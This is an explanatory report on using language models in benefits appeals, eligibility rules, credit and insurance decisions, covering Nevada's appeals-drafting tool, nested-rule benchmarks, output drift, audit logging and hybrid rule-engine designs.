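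According to the award entry, referees' decisions and feedback will also be used to refine the tool. That works if the referees' corrections are good. If signed rulings also go into the database of earlier appeals, an error that one referee missed could appear as a precedent in another referee's draft. A committee was to monitor the tool for bias and invented content weekly during development but only quarterly once it was live, so a new fault could affect three months of rulings before the committee met.

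### Errors that survive into court

A claimant who loses the appeal can go to district court, but Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that the court cannot replace the referee's judgment on questions of fact with its own. A factual error in a signed ruling is therefore harder to undo than the same error in the agency's first decision.

A claimant might quit because of unsafe machinery and testify that she had complained to her employer twice. If the referee signs a draft stating that she never complained, the invented fact becomes the referee's finding. Her lawyer could argue that nothing in the record supports it, but would first have to compare the ruling with the transcript. If the employer had denied receiving any complaint, the record would support either version, and the court would probably leave the finding alone even if the referee had never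 weighed the two accounts. A wrong statute is easier to challenge, because the limit Carmona describes applies to facts.

Matthew Dahl, a co-author of the study of legal research tools, warned that officials and courts may struggle to find where an error began once a person has edited a model's draft. If DETR keeps the retrieved passages, the original draft and the signed ruling, a lawyer can see whether a false statement came from the model or the referee. But these records would not show why the model wrote a sentence, or whether a referee who left it unchanged agreed with it or skimmed past it.

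### What claimants know

DETR does not need a claimant's consent to use the tool on an appeal. Driscoll wrote that claimants cannot opt out and that it was unclear whether the agency would tell them. State senator Dina Neal, a Democrat, objects that Nevada is contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge".

Meaningful consent would be hard to get, because someone with no income is likely to agree to anything that promises a quicker ruling. To give claimants a real choice, DETR would have to offer a referee-written ruling just as quickly. Telling claimants that a model drafted the ruling would be much easier, since one added sentence would be enough. Claimants who know this have a reason to check whether the ruling mentions every document and quotes current law. Colorado will require a similar disclosure from 2027.

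Sewell defends the tool on accuracy as well as speed, telling The Nevada Independent that he wants eligible people to get their benefits and that the rulings must stand up in court. The agency also stresses security, noting that the data stay in the continental United States and that the state controls the encryption keys. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and believes the platform is secure. He is more concerned about invented content, bias and reviewers who trust the drafts too much. AFSCME Local 4041, a union for state workers, says AI should never replace its members' judgment. DETR says that it does not, but this is true only to the extent that referees form their own judgment.

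According to Lyle, Neal told a committee meeting in August 2026 that nobody had reviewed where the state's AI systems had failed or where automation bias might have occurred. She wants to know how many errors needed a human response and did not get one. For the appeals tool, that is the number missing from the calculation above. If agencies reply that everything is fine, she intends to ask for an audit. The committee agreed to pursue a bill that would require transparency about government AI and protection against bias in automated decisions. Lisa Cole, a Republican assemblywoman, worried that the bill might conflict with President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI regulation. Neal argued that an executive order does not necessarily bind a state. The legislature will consider the bill in the session that begins on 1 February 2027.

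## Applying nested rules and repeating past decisions

In testing, Nevada's appeals tool sometimes cited the wrong law. A language model can also misapply a law even when the correct text is in its prompt. The risk is greatest where a rule's exceptions have their own exceptions, as in many benefits, immigration and insurance rules. Language models have become much better at applying these nested rules. But the same model may answer the same case differently in another run or another month, so an organisation may be unable to reproduce a decision it has to defend.

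### An exception to an exception

Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells a rule engine, built a benchmark of nested rules and published the current version in July 2026. One part of the benchmark uses an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews. A pilot needs at least 500 flight hours and a licence. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Pilots with at least 1,000 hours are exempt whatever their age or mission.

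Let Q mean that the pilot has the 500 hours and the licence, S that the pilot is 60 or over, O that the mission is orbital, and V that the pilot has at least 1,000 hours. The rule is:

requirement met if and only if Q or (S and not O) or V

| Pilot | Q | S and not O | V | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 61, 200 hours, no licence, suborbital mission | No | Yes | No | Met |
| Aged 61, 200 hours, no licence, orbital mission | No | No | No | Not met |
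| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No | No | Yes | Met |

One case in the benchmark is a 59-year-old pilot who qualifies only through the 1,000-hour exemption. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the pilot in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer each time. Simpson and colleagues think most of the models treated the exemption as if it depended on age.

### Wrongful refusals and a stronger prompt

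The benchmark has 225 cases: 99 on two real requirements for British citizenship, 68 on the spacecraft law, and 58 on an invented construction insurance policy modelled on London market clauses. The models received the full text of the rules and the facts as labelled values, so they did not have to find anything in documents. Simpson and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the majority answer.

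The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship cases, where there are several ways to qualify but the rules are not deeply nested. On the spacecraft law, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right, and all seven errors were wrongful refusals. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, the model was wrong all 70 times.

If the model had the same chance p of success in every trial, it would fail 70 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^70, which drops below 5 percent once p is above about 4.2 percent. The errors were therefore systematic, and an agency that ran each case several times and took the majority answer would have refused the same people.

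A stronger prompt included a warning about chains of exceptions and an instruction to evaluate each exemption independently. With this prompt, wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now also made 20 wrongful approvals, and its score fell to 44 of 68. It approved pilots with 499 flight hours, pilots with expired medical certificates, and older pilots on orbital missions. GPT-5.4 answered every spacecraft case correctly with the plain prompt and made one error with the stronger one.

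An agency that adds a tribunal's ruling to a prompt also risks causing new errors. However, this stronger prompt was only one attempt. The researchers planned to compare three others, including one with worked examples, but had not done so by July.

### Same model name, different answers

In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated parts of the test using the same prompt and model names. They added 16 cases to the construction set.

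| Model and rules | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, construction insurance | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

Sonnet's drop of two could be ordinary variation between runs, but Opus 4.6's improvement can't be, because in March it failed each of the seven cases all ten times. One of GPT-5.4's March errors also disappeared. It had refused a claim on a £500 million project, which was exactly at the threshold for a more generous rule, but accepted the same claim on an £800 million project.

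Neither vendor announced a new version, and the researchers concluded that the models had changed without notice. This is the most likely explanation, but the researchers do not show what changed at the vendors. Faults in their own test software had also affected earlier versions of the paper. They corrected GPT-5.3's score on 11 construction cases from 27 to 64 percent because the software had cut off some answers, and they withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce.

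Even a model update that improves decisions creates a problem for an agency if the vendor doesn't announce it. Suppose the agency refused a pilot's application in March and, after such an update, approved an identical one in April. It might not know that the model had changed, so it would have no reason to reopen the March refusals.

An agency can reduce this risk. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (Hatzesberger and Nonneman, 2025) advises insurers to request a specific dated version of a model and to rerun a fixed set of test cases after any change. An agency that is not told about changes would have to run the tests on a schedule. Simpson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-5.4 at about 2 cents a case, so running all 225 cases once would cost about $4.50. Nightly tests would probably have revealed the improvement in Opus 4.6 within a day, but they would miss a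 change that affected only cases outside the test set.

### What the comparison with the engine proves

The company's engine scored 225 out of 225, which was guaranteed because the correct answers come from the same rules it runs. If the researchers had misread the citizenship law when they encoded it, the engine would have repeated the mistake and still received full marks. A co-author who is an immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship cases. A non-lawyer wrote the construction cases, and no insurance specialist checked them. The company has published the cases, prompts and results, so others can look for errors.

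The engine's lead over the best models had also mostly disappeared by April, so the researchers wrote 20 harder construction cases. GPT-5.4 matched the engine by getting all 20 right at low reasoning effort. At its default setting, which uses no extended reasoning, it got 19. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models, since a score of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. GPT-5.4 at its default setting, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all got the same case wrong. They approved a claim because the project was large enough for enhanced cover, although the claim had already failed an earlier condition.

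LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks that other researchers created, is a fairer test because Simpson and colleagues did not choose the correct answers. They used 949 cases from nine of its tasks. Each case gives the facts as text, so Sonnet 4.6 extracted them before the engine applied the rules, which makes this a test of a hybrid design.

| System | Correct answers out of 949 | Accuracy |
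|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 extracting facts, engine deciding | 900 | 94.8 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 | 92.6 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 | 91.8 percent |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 | 62.7 percent |

GPT-5.4's low score is mostly due to the prompt. On one task, the standard LegalBench prompt, which includes worked examples, led it to answer "yes" to 304 of 308 questions. Without the examples, its score on the 154 cases used in the comparison rose from 83 to 143. The rule engine scored 150 on the same cases.

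The engine's lead over the two Claude models is statistically significant, but it depends partly on which tasks the researchers picked. They chose three of the nine because the rules suited the engine, and they had seen those test cases while developing its instructions. On the 850 cases in the six tasks they drew at random, the engine got 13 more right than Opus 4.7 and 8 more than Sonnet 4.6, differences that could be due to chance. The gap between the engine and Sonnet was widest on a type of loan clause, where the engine got all 27 cases right, Opus got 26 and Sonnet got 16.

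Vendors have since released stronger models, so these scores don't measure how often current models misapply nested rules. The results from 2026 suggest that the engine was already only slightly more accurate than the models and that the gap was shrinking. The engine is still more stable, however well the models score, because it gives the same answer to the same case until somebody changes its rules.

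### Why identical input can produce different answers

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the choice of each next token as the clearest source of variation within the model itself. The probabilities behind that choice come from scores that the model gives the tokens. With z(i) for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the standard formula is:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)/T)

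Suppose "refuse" scores 0.4 more than "approve" and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses about 60 percent of the time, and at 0.2, about 88 percent. At zero, the software always picks "refuse" because it has the higher score. For random choices, the software uses a generator that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. An organisation can therefore repeat even a random choice if it fixes the seed and everything else that affects the scores.

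Keeping everything else the same is harder, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives zero, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. An applicant's result may therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at the time.

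The company tested this by giving a large open model the same prompt, a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The experiment measured changes in wording, so it does not show how often a loan decision would change.

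Rounding can affect correctness too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy across the combinations was about 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 1 point on another mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, it was zero on the first test and close to zero on the second.

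Reasoning models varied more than the others because they write much longer answers, and an early difference can lead to a different line of argument. In one example, the model's two most likely next words were "know" at 49.75 percent and "have" at 43.91 percent. In another setup, "have" was at 46.65 percent and "know" at 46.64 percent, so the model chose "have" and continued from there.

The model may also receive different input for the same application if the software retrieves policy passages or checks a live database, and either has changed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a random seed cannot keep a database entry fixed or control the hidden workings of a vendor's service.

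Vendors also retire models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 while Simpson and colleagues were still working on their study. When they tried in April to repeat the study's March test, they received a message that the model did not exist.

### Output drift in financial tasks

Output drift is a change in a model's answers to the same input, either between runs or after an update. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured drift between runs for five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing database queries and summarising information for clients. They ran each model on each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of identical answers at temperature 0.

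| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen's figure fell to 56 percent and Granite's to 88 percent on questions about filings, but both stayed at 100 percent on the other tasks.

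Khatchadourian and Franco go further than their data support when they conclude that small models are suitable for all regulated financial tasks and that the largest one they tested is not. Even 16 identical answers out of 16 are compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81 percent. The study also cannot separate the effect of a model's size from that of its design or the way a company runs it, and the reasoning model that varied so much in the tests by Yuan and colleagues had only 7 billion parameters. Khatchadourian and Franco both work at IBM, which makes Granite, although Qwen did equally well at temperature zero.

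The measure is also a poor guide to whether decisions are reliable. It counts any change in wording as drift, even if the meaning is the same, and a model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times gets a perfect score. The paper acknowledges that it measures repeatability rather than correctness. It also applies its findings to credit decisions without having tested any.

A later study, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), examined decisions directly. The models investigated invented compliance alerts and data errors by calling tools, such as a sanctions check or a customer profile, and then chose one of three outcomes. The study analysed 2,957 runs. On the compliance alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 82 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4 for 72 percent and Gemini Flash for 68 percent. Qwen2.5-7B reached the same decision in all eight runs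 for every case.

These percentages depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, three runs will all agree about 73 percent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight runs only about 43 percent. Qwen's result is therefore stronger than it looks beside the others, though it does not show that Qwen's decisions were right.

A model can also reach the same decision through a different investigation. On the data errors, Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84 percent of cases but repeated the sequence of tools in only 26 percent. In one case, a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have missed the difference. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes used the same tools in the same order but reached a different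 decision.

### What a log must hold

To reread a past decision, an auditor needs a record of what the model received, what it produced, and what people did with the output. To run the decision again, the auditor also needs a working copy of the system.

| Part of the decision | Record needed to reread it | Also needed to replay it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The documents and facts the model received | The same material in its original form and order |
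| Instructions | The full prompt, including any policy text | Any software that assembles the prompt |
| Retrieved material | The passages added to the prompt | The stored passages, or a copy of the database from that day |
| Model | Exact name and version | The weights, or continued access to the same version |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limit, as actually sent | Seed, number format, serving software, hardware and control of batching |
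| Tools | Each request and the result it returned | Stored results, and a way to handle requests the model did not make the first time |
| Output | The complete answer and any reasoning returned | The software that turned the answer into a decision |
| Human review | Who reviewed the output, when, and what they changed | Nothing can replay this part |

Khatchadourian's own study shows how easily a log can mislead. Its logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the vendor's default. When the software could not find a decision in a compliance answer, it entered "investigate", and the log did not distinguish these entries from real decisions. When a decision changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs without the tool results, which would have been the most useful evidence. An auditor of a lender or a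 benefits agency should therefore read the logs and also check that the logging works.

Ojewale and colleagues propose storing digital fingerprints and summaries of requests and answers, and keeping the full text in separate files under stricter access. This protects applicants' privacy, but a fingerprint can only confirm that a file is unchanged. If the organisation deletes the file, nobody can recover the application from its fingerprint. The proposal also leaves out some technical settings, and even a setting as minor as the number format can affect whether a decision can be replayed exactly.

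A rule engine's log is much smaller. For the refusal in the benefits example, it has to hold only three facts about the household, the rule version, and the five steps of the trace. If two runs give different results, staff can find the first step where they differ, which they can't do with a language model's log.

Rule engines can also fail to reproduce a past decision. If an engine checks a live bank balance or calculates an age from today's date, and the agency does not store the value it used, a later run may give a different result. But with a rule engine, the agency can list every fact the rules use and make sure it stores them all.

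### How long a decision has to remain checkable

Regulation B's 25-month rule requires a lender that told an applicant its decision in March 2026 to keep the records until April 2028. If the lender used GPT-5.3 to make the decision, it could have kept every record and still been unable to replay the decision by April 2026, about two years before the retention period ends.

Such a lender might still comply with Regulation B, because the requirement covers records rather than a working copy of the model. But if the applicant alleged discrimination, an expert could not change one fact and rerun the retired language model, as they could with a stored scorecard. The expert could run the test only on a successor, and the lender could reply that the successor is a different model.

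The EU's AI Act sets an even shorter minimum of six months for keeping logs. Disputes can outlast both periods. In 2017, Michigan was still reviewing fraud findings from 2013. Its reviewers knew which written rules had produced the findings, so they could find the errors without restoring an old version of the software.

An organisation can set a longer period, but it can enforce this only for things it controls. It can store prompts, answers and retrieved passages for ten years. If it rents the model, it needs a contract requiring the vendor to keep the version available or rerun old cases on request. The contract should also cover the settings and serving software, because keeping the same weights does not guarantee the same answers.

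### Replaying a fixed open model

A defender of language models can reply that these are faults of rented services. An organisation can download a model with open weights, run it on its own computers and never change it. Some of the tests above used a model with 7 billion parameters, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even the 235-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab used needs only about 470 gigabytes. A lender can easily store either for 25 months.

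Software for exact repetition exists too. In a speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's method increased the time for 1,000 answers by about 62 percent, from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a version built into SGLang, a widely available program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-42, which adds overhead mainly to the requests that need exact repetition. A bank could use such a system to require exact repetition for loan decisions and run its other work at full speed.

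This reply is largely right. Exact replay is an engineering problem that an organisation can solve if it chooses a suitable model and plans for replay from the start. It has to keep the weights, the serving software and probably some of the original hardware, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that results may differ on another processor type or software version. The organisation also gives up automatic improvements. If it had frozen Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and the vendor had allowed it, it would have kept the seven wrongful refusals until it noticed them and chose a new version.

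Replay also makes it easier to test the reasons for a decision. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, a lender can remove the late payments, run the file once more and know that any change in the result came from removing them. The lender doesn't need 20 runs to separate that effect from random variation.

A repeated answer can look more certain than it is. A model that gives "refuse" a probability of 50.1 percent and "approve" 49.9 percent will refuse every time at temperature zero, but a slight change in the wording of the application might reverse the result. The organisation should store the probabilities with the answer if the system provides them, although a high probability would not show that the decision was correct, or explain it.

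Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently wrong on the spacecraft law, with 70 wrong answers out of 70. An auditor who replayed the decisions would have confirmed each refusal but not learned which exception the model had misapplied. If a rule engine had made the same mistake, its trace would have shown whether it checked the 1,000-hour exemption and what result it recorded.

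## Language models for intake, rules for the decision

Hybrid designs keep the rule trace by using a language model to read or write, while explicit rules make the decision.

The invented benefit has a monthly income limit of 1,800 and a savings limit of 3,000, which is waived for disability. An agency could have a model draft these conditions as code from the policy manual, then have staff test and approve the code before using it on any application. It could instead write the rules by hand and have a model fill in the income, savings and disability entries from bank statements and letters. If the policy waived the savings limit for "serious hardship" rather than disability, the agency could ask a model whether a letter shows serious hardship and have the rule engine do the rest.

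| Oversight function | Model drafts the rules | Model extracts the facts | Model judges one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection before use | Staff can read every rule | Staff can read the rules but have to test the extraction | Staff can read everything except how the model will judge the condition |
| Trace | Complete | Complete from the extracted facts onwards | Records the model's judgment but not what produced it |
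| True reason | Follows from the trace | Follows from the trace, but is false if the model misread the file | Names the right condition, but the model's stated grounds may be unfaithful |
| Replay | Exact | Exact from stored facts, but a second extraction may differ | Exact from a stored judgment, but a second judgment may differ |
| Correction of similar cases | A search finds every case the faulty rule decided | Works for faulty rules, but staff have to reread documents to find extraction errors | A search finds every case that depended on the condition, but someone has to judge each again |

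An agency that combines two of these designs takes on the weaknesses of both.

### Drafting rules from policy text

The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes early experiments by a team at Georgetown University. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two chatbots on the rules for SNAP (the federal food-assistance programme) and Medicaid in seven states.

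In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the state manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right. When software retrieved passages from the manuals for it, it got almost everything right. One exception was Georgia's certification period, the time before a household must prove its eligibility again. The relevant passage was missing from the document collection, and the model supplied a wrong value instead of leaving a blank.

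Writing the logic was harder than filling in values. The team gave GPT-4o the part of Georgia's SNAP manual on who must register for work and asked for a working program. A short prompt produced a program that gave wrong answers and could crash because it used the applicant's school status without collecting it. A detailed prompt produced partially correct code. The team also had the model summarise the policy, turn the summary into an outline and turn the outline into code, but this lost details. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as required to register but omitted the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a young child. The outline exempted all carers, whoever they cared for, and the final program did not run.

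Newer models do far better, at least on tax. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn 2025 US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with a separate function for each line of a form. Software ran each program on sample returns that gave the correct value for every line, and had the model rewrite any function that produced a wrong value. The researchers then tested the finished programs on returns that accountants had written and the models had not seen. The table gives the percentage of returns with no errors.

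| Approach | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the return itself | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| The same, with web search | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Model writes a program, without repair | 95 | 52.5 | 55 |
| Program with ordinary debugging | 100 | 95 | 92.5 |
| Program with line-by-line repair | 100 | 85 | 72.5 |

Ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program after seeing how it ran, did as well as the researchers' own line-by-line method for GPT-6 and better for the two Claude models. The comparison between programs and direct answers is inexact, because the percentages are consistent with 50 returns for direct answers and 40 for programs, while the paper describes 51. But the gap is too large for this mismatch to explain.

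Tax forms suit this approach unusually well. Their instructions give the calculation for each line in language written for ordinary taxpayers, and another project had already produced sample returns with every intermediate value. The Georgetown team had no test cases from policy experts, so it had to judge its programs by reading them. A benefits agency would probably have to write its own test cases.

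### Tests that repeat a misreading

The invented benefit has three yes-or-no conditions, so eight test cases cover every combination. A policy with 20 such conditions has more than a million combinations, so staff have to choose which ones to test. They also have to decide the right answer for each test case. If they misread the policy and the model's code contains the same error, the code passes the tests.

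Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested coded rules for which South Korean companies count as small or medium-sized against what happened in practice. When the size limits changed in 2015, a transitional clause in an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Someone who coded only the main text would miss this clause. Coding it, along with a limit on how often a company can use a grace period, raised agreement with companies' annual reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent.

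The addendum also leaves it unclear whether these companies could claim a three-year grace period once the transitional protection ended. Bae's code assumed that they could not. Tests written by Bae, or by a reviewer who agreed, would have passed without revealing the other reading. The two readings gave different answers for 189 annual reports. The company's statement matched Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other reading in 59. These statements show how companies described themselves, which does not prove what the law requires, but they exposed the disagreement.

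A benefits agency could use past tribunal rulings in the same way, because its programmers did not write them. Coded rules can also be used to check the agency. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encoded California's food-benefit rules to check decisions and the agency's stated reasons, using 50 cases.

Once staff approve the code, the agency no longer uses the language model. It has an ordinary rule engine, which can fail as Michigan's did.

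### Rules drafted from health insurance plans

Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, applied rule drafting to health insurance. One of them works at UnitedHealth's Optum division. Their system asks whether a plan covers a given medical procedure:

1. Software finds the passages in the plan that govern the procedure. The researchers trained it on passages that about 20 medical coding specialists had selected.
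2. A language model lists yes-or-no attributes of the procedure, such as whether it involves an implant.
3. The model turns the plan's passages into rules about those attributes.
4. A rule engine finds the rule that matches the procedure and shows it to a human reviewer, who makes the decision.

The researchers compared the results with human decisions on 814 procedures in each of seven plans. The rules were right 87 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 82 percent of the time when it answered directly from the whole plan, and 92 percent when it received only the retrieved passages. Two other models reached 94 percent with the retrieved passages. Retrieval therefore improved accuracy, but some of that gain was lost when the passages were turned into rules.

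Running the rules on 11,000 procedures costs about $22, compared with $4,840 to $9,680 for giving the models the same passages and asking them directly. This saving looks overstated, because at the quoted price of $2 per million input tokens, $9,680 would pay for about 440,000 tokens per procedure, and the system retrieves at most ten short passages. The $9,680 figure makes sense only if it covers many plans.

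In 26.5 percent of the errors, no rule matched the procedure. Software can detect this and send the case to a person. In the other 73.5 percent, a rule matched but was wrong, usually because the model had left out a relevant attribute. There were about 740 errors in 5,698 decisions, so roughly 540 wrong results had a clear rule attached. The paper describes people reviewing each result, but it doesn't describe anyone approving the rules before use. A reviewer who sees a plausible rule also has to check it against the plan.

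### When a model extracts the facts

An extraction error leaves even less evidence in the trace. Suppose an engine needs eight facts and a model reads each one correctly 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of cases with every fact right is:

0.97^8 ≈ 0.78

So about 22 cases in 100 contain at least one wrong fact. The table shows the percentage of cases with every fact right, by number of facts and level of accuracy.

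| Accuracy per fact | 4 facts | 8 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 89 | 78 | 54 |
| 99 percent | 96 | 92 | 82 |
| 99.9 percent | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98 |

Some of these errors don't change the decision. If the model reads savings of 1,000 as 1,200, the household is still under the limit. Errors may also cluster in certain cases, such as those with bad scans. If they all fell in the same 3 percent of cases, the other 97 percent would have no errors.

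The 22 faulty traces look just like the 78 correct ones. When savings are misread as 400, as in the earlier example, someone has to compare the entry with the bank statement to find the error.

An agency can estimate the error rate by having staff reread a sample. If they find 15 errors in 500 facts, the rate is 3 percent, with a plausible range of about 1.8 to 4.9 percent. If each case has eight facts and errors are independent, between about 67 and 86 percent of cases would have every fact right. That range is too wide to be useful, so the agency would need a larger sample.

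Extraction can also determine which questions the system asks. Leonelli, whose conceptual design uses a network of probabilities instead of fixed rules, calls the step from ordinary language to formal variables its most uncertain part. If the system uses the model's first reading to choose which variables matter, a fact the model missed may never come up again. For example, if the model overlooks a sentence about a disabled son, the system might skip the disability question. Leonelli's remedy for benefits is to include employment, income, residence and contribution record in every case, and to send inconsistent entries back to the model for rechecking.

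### The cost of auditability in a triage service

The best evidence on the drawbacks of an extraction design in daily use comes from Noora Health, a non-profit health service in India that answers WhatsApp messages from families, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service identifies messages that need urgent care. The setting is very different from credit or benefits, because nurses and doctors review the flagged messages, a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm, and nobody is claiming a legal entitlement.

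A model translates each message into English, then picks out symptoms from a list of 184 that clinicians compiled, along with context such as the stage of pregnancy. A rule engine decides whether the message is an emergency. During pregnancy, for example, burning urination counts as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. Noora Health's earlier system had a model decide directly, using a list of danger signs. The researchers also tested a model that decided directly with the clinicians' full rules in its prompt. The test set had 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies.

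| System | Emergencies caught | Flagged messages that were emergencies | Cost per message, US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with danger signs | 56.5 percent | 65.4 percent | 0.099 |
| Model with the full rules | 83.7 percent | 58.6 percent | 0.060 |
| Model extracts, engine decides | 81.0 percent | 62.0 percent | 0.093 |

Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. The differences in accuracy between the last two systems could be due to chance, so the engine mainly gives Noora Health auditability, at about 1.5 times the cost. For 50,000 messages a month, that is about $46.50 instead of $30, excluding translation. The hybrid still costs slightly less than the system it replaced, but Jagga and colleagues call the extra cost a real obstacle to growth. The figures also exclude the clinicians' work on the list of symptoms.

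When a language model extracts the facts and a rule engine makes the decision, staff can trace each mistake to the extraction or the rules. A pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, so the engine missed the emergency. Clinicians had to widen the rule. Another woman asked about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs. The model recorded "breathing difficulty", and the engine treated the mother as an emergency. The rule was correct, so engineers had to fix the extraction. Staff could tell these errors apart only by comparing the extracted facts with the original message.

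Noora Health has used the system on 152,421 messages since June 2026. Nurses marked 17.8 percent of flagged messages as false alarms. They did not report more missed emergencies than before, though they can report only those they notice. Clinicians have added 48 rules without changing the model's prompt, so they did not need to retest the model each time. Adding a symptom is riskier because it changes the list the model uses, which may affect how the model reads other messages.

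### Judging a vague condition inside fixed rules

Some policy conditions cannot be reduced to a simple fact. Yu (2026), in *From Unstructured Policy to Computable Coverage*, argues that insurers use terms such as "medically necessary" partly to preserve their own discretion. The policy does not contain enough information to settle every case, so even a better reader could not extract a complete rule from it. Yu works for Zyter, the WISeR contractor in Arizona, and tested a proposed system on only six invented scenarios. But the two back-surgery policies in the paper show how far insurers differ. One requires 12 weeks of non-surgical treatment first and the other requires six months, so a model that relied on its general knowledge of medical necessity could apply the wrong standard.

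An insurer can write the criteria it can specify as rules and leave the rest to a model. For back surgery, the rule engine could check the diagnosis, the length of earlier treatment and any exclusions. The model would judge only whether the record shows that the earlier treatment failed. If the model finds that it does not, the trace records that judgment as the reason for refusal. The insurer can then find every refusal that depended on that judgment, which it could not do if the model had only labelled the surgery unnecessary.

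In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division of work on medical bills. Ordinary software finds the fee catalogue in force on the date of treatment, then checks whether each billed code exists, whether the quantity is within the limit and whether any two codes exclude each other. For each item, a language model judges whether the doctor's notes support it, contradict it or lack required information. If the model answers "supported" or "contradicted", it must quote the notes. Fixed rules combine the results, and the software approves a bill only if the bill passes every check and the model finds every item supported.

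The researchers compared this with giving a model the entire catalogue and asking for a decision. They ran four open models once each on 36 invented cases.

| Model | Correct, hybrid | Correct, model alone | Wrongly approved, hybrid | Wrongly approved, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

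The hybrid was more accurate for two models and less accurate for the other two. The test is small, and a language model drafted the cases before two of the researchers edited them, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on real bills.

The record was more useful than one would expect from the accuracy figures. One bill included the code "I1", which was not in the catalogue. Used alone, Qwen3 14B wrote that no rule applied to the code but approved the bill anyway. In the hybrid, a missing rule automatically prevents approval. A reviewer can see that the missing rule blocked the bill, even though the notes supported its other item.

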